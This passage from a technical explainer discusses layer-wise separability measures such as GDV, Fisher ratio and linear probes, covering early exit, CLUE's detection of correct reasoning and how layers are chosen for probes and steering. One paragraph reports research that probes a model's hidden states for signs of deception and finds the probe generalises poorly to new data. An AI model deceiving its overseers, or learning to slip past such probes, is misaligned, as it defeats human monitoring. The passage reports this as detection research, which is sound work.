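They report that the hidden layers had become more separable, as measured by GDV, but warn that better separability does not allow firm predictions about accuracy. In LeNet-5, for example, the classifier on the third hidden layer did relatively badly on CIFAR-10 but had a lower loss on CIFAR-100 than any other classifier, including the network's own output. They recommend treating the position of the hidden classifiers as another setting to tune.

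A high separability score is much less useful as a diagnostic when separability is a training target. In an ordinary network, rising separability in the early layers is a by-product of training, so it reveals something about how the network solves the task. In a network with losses on its hidden layers, it mainly confirms that the optimiser reduced those losses. Alain and Bengio made a related point about the reverse experiment, training a network to make some layers less useful to linear classifiers. The probes would then feed a signal back into the model and no longer be "non-invasive".

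The training loss can also fall while separability stays the same. Suppose a hidden layer outputs 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and its classifier applies the logistic function to that number to get the probability of the first class. The log loss is 0.31. Multiplying the outputs by five lowers it to 0.007, although the classes were already perfectly separable.

If a layer scores low even when it is trained to separate the classes, it may be too narrow or too early in the network. Held-out scores also show whether the separation extends to new images.

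### Stopping at an intermediate layer

Classifiers on hidden layers also make early exit possible. The network processes an input layer by layer and stops as soon as one of these classifiers is confident enough, so easy inputs use less computation than hard ones.

Suppose a network has 12 layers that each take the same amount of computation, and an exit after the fourth. If 60% of images leave at that exit, the average image passes through 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.2 layers, which reduces computation by 40%. If the exit classifies 97% of those images correctly and the full network would have classified 98% of them correctly, overall accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points.

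A separability curve can help researchers choose where to put an early exit, but not which inputs should use it, because GDV and probe accuracy each give one number for a whole dataset. The decision for each input depends on whether the classifier's confidence is reliable, so the confidence threshold has to be set on held-out data. Exiting early must also save more computation than the extra classifiers use.

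### Correct and incorrect reasoning in language models

Some language models write a long passage of step-by-step reasoning before their answer. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the hidden-layer outputs at the end of this passage show if the answer is correct.

At every layer, CLUE subtracts the output vector at the start of the reasoning from the one at the end. It averages these differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, giving each layer two class means. To classify a new solution, it measures the distance from the solution's own difference to each mean, averages the distances over all layers, and picks the nearer class. The method needs labelled examples but no gradient training.

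The table shows results on problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome.

| Model and test | Baseline | CLUE | Correct solutions recognised | Incorrect solutions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 80.9% | 72.9% | 87.4% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 85.2% | 82.9% | 86.4% |
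| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 81.1% | 89.5% | 51.3% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 70.1% |

CLUE works well for the smaller model, but for Polaris-4B its accuracy is only about two points above the baseline, although it recognises many incorrect solutions and the baseline recognises none. On questions from other fields, such as physics and law, CLUE classified 60.4% of Nemotron's solutions correctly, compared with 54.0% for GPT-4o as a judge. If the counts listed with these results refer to correct and incorrect solutions, always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.4%.

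The class means may also partly reflect how hard a problem is. Liang and colleagues sampled correct and incorrect solutions separately, so the correct ones probably came more often from easy problems. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a linear probe on the hidden-layer output at the last word of a programming task to predict, before the model wrote any code, whether that code would pass its tests. The probe reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for task length alone. CLUE subtracts the vector at the start of the reasoning, which may remove some of this information but not necessarily all.

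Comparing solutions to the same problem is a better test because it holds difficulty constant. Liang and colleagues generated 64 solutions per problem and took a majority vote among the 16 that CLUE ranked highest. For Nemotron on AIME 2024, this raised accuracy from 56.7% with all 64 votes to 70.0%, a gain of four problems out of 30. Several other combinations of model and benchmark improved less or not at all. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Polaris-4B's top-ranked solution was correct less often than a random one (52.5% against 55.2%).

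### Why the distance between class means is not enough

Liang and colleagues also plotted the distance between the two class means at each layer. It rose with depth and usually peaked in the last layers, which they interpret as growing separability. But this distance ignores the spread of the points, which the Fisher ratio takes into account. Suppose two classes of equal size have Gaussian distributions along one direction:

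| Distance between means | Standard deviation of each class | Fisher ratio | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 98% |
| 20 | 5 | 8 | 98% |
| 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 69% |

The distance can therefore grow while separability stays the same or falls. This matters in practice for language models because each block adds its output to the vector it receives, and the vectors usually grow longer with depth.

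*Emotion2Skill* (2026) explains that if the classes are Gaussian and share a covariance matrix, the lowest error a linear classifier can reach depends on the distances between class means relative to that covariance. So the plots that Liang and colleagues made of individual solutions are better evidence than the distances alone, because they also show the spread. The classes overlap in the early layers and form distinct clusters in the last.

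The same problem affects the CLUE classifier, which averages unscaled distances over layers. Suppose a new solution lies at distances of 1 and 2 from the correct and incorrect means in one layer, and 102 and 100 in another. The first layer clearly favours "correct" and the second barely favours "incorrect", but the average distances are 51.5 and 51, so CLUE classifies the solution as incorrect. Dividing each layer's distances by that layer's typical spread would prevent this.

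*Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) selects layer 32 of the language model Qwen3-8B for telling apart different solutions to an arithmetic puzzle. It chooses the layer by combining distances between means with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own class with its distance to the nearest other class.

### Does the highest score pick the best layers?

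In *When Answers Stray from Questions*, Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) trained a small neural network to detect false answers from the hidden-layer outputs of a language model. To choose the network's input layers, they scored each of the language model's layers on training data by the ratio of between-class to within-class spread. They compared this method with simpler ways of choosing layers, using five of the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B on a set of trivia questions.

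| How the five layers were chosen | Layers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Last five | 35–39 | 84.3% |
| Highest scores | 19–23 | 84.9% |
| At random | varied | 86.5% |
| Evenly spaced | 0, 10, 20, 29, 39 | 86.8% |
| High scores, with a penalty for similar layers | 10, 19, 26, 33, 39 | 87.3% |

The five highest-scoring layers did worse than five random ones because they were neighbours and held much the same information. Adding a second copy of a feature with a Fisher ratio of 4 leaves the combined ratio at 4, but adding an independent feature with a ratio of only 1 raises it to 5. The penalty for similar layers fixed the problem, though it beat even spacing by about 0.4 points, similar to the variation that Yao and colleagues report for random choices.

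When a detector uses a single layer, the exact choice often matters little. For each of 50 random splits, Di Cicco used cross-validation within the training data to choose one of the last eight layers of a 36-layer model, then tested that layer on separate tasks. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 splits, and the eight layers' average cross-validated AUCs ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar plateau in three language models. AUC varied little from three-eighths of the depth onwards, and the AUC of the layer used in the study was never more than 0.006 below the best.

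A change in the data can matter far more than the choice of layer. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) looked for signs of deception in a 32-layer model. They scored each layer by cross-validated AUC along the mean-difference direction and chose layer 12, which scored 1.000. The best probe at that layer scored only 0.722 on two differently constructed datasets combined. Because they fitted probes only at layer 12, we can't tell whether another layer would have transferred better.

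Separability is a less dependable guide to where steering will work. Bajwa and Poesio found that two other behaviours were best steered at layers 6–10 but best detected at layers 19 and 20. In one test in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering at the layer with the highest probe accuracy had an effect of 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. The paper suggests that a probe can separate any two groups in 2,304 dimensions. That would explain high accuracy on training data, but cross-validation showed that these probes also worked on new examples. A more likely explanation is that the model's output did not depend on the direction the probe had found.

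In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) steered four Qwen3 models towards more productive reasoning steps. They chose the layer by linear separability, then checked the choice by steering at other depths. Steering worked best at about 60–80% of the depth, close to where separability was highest.
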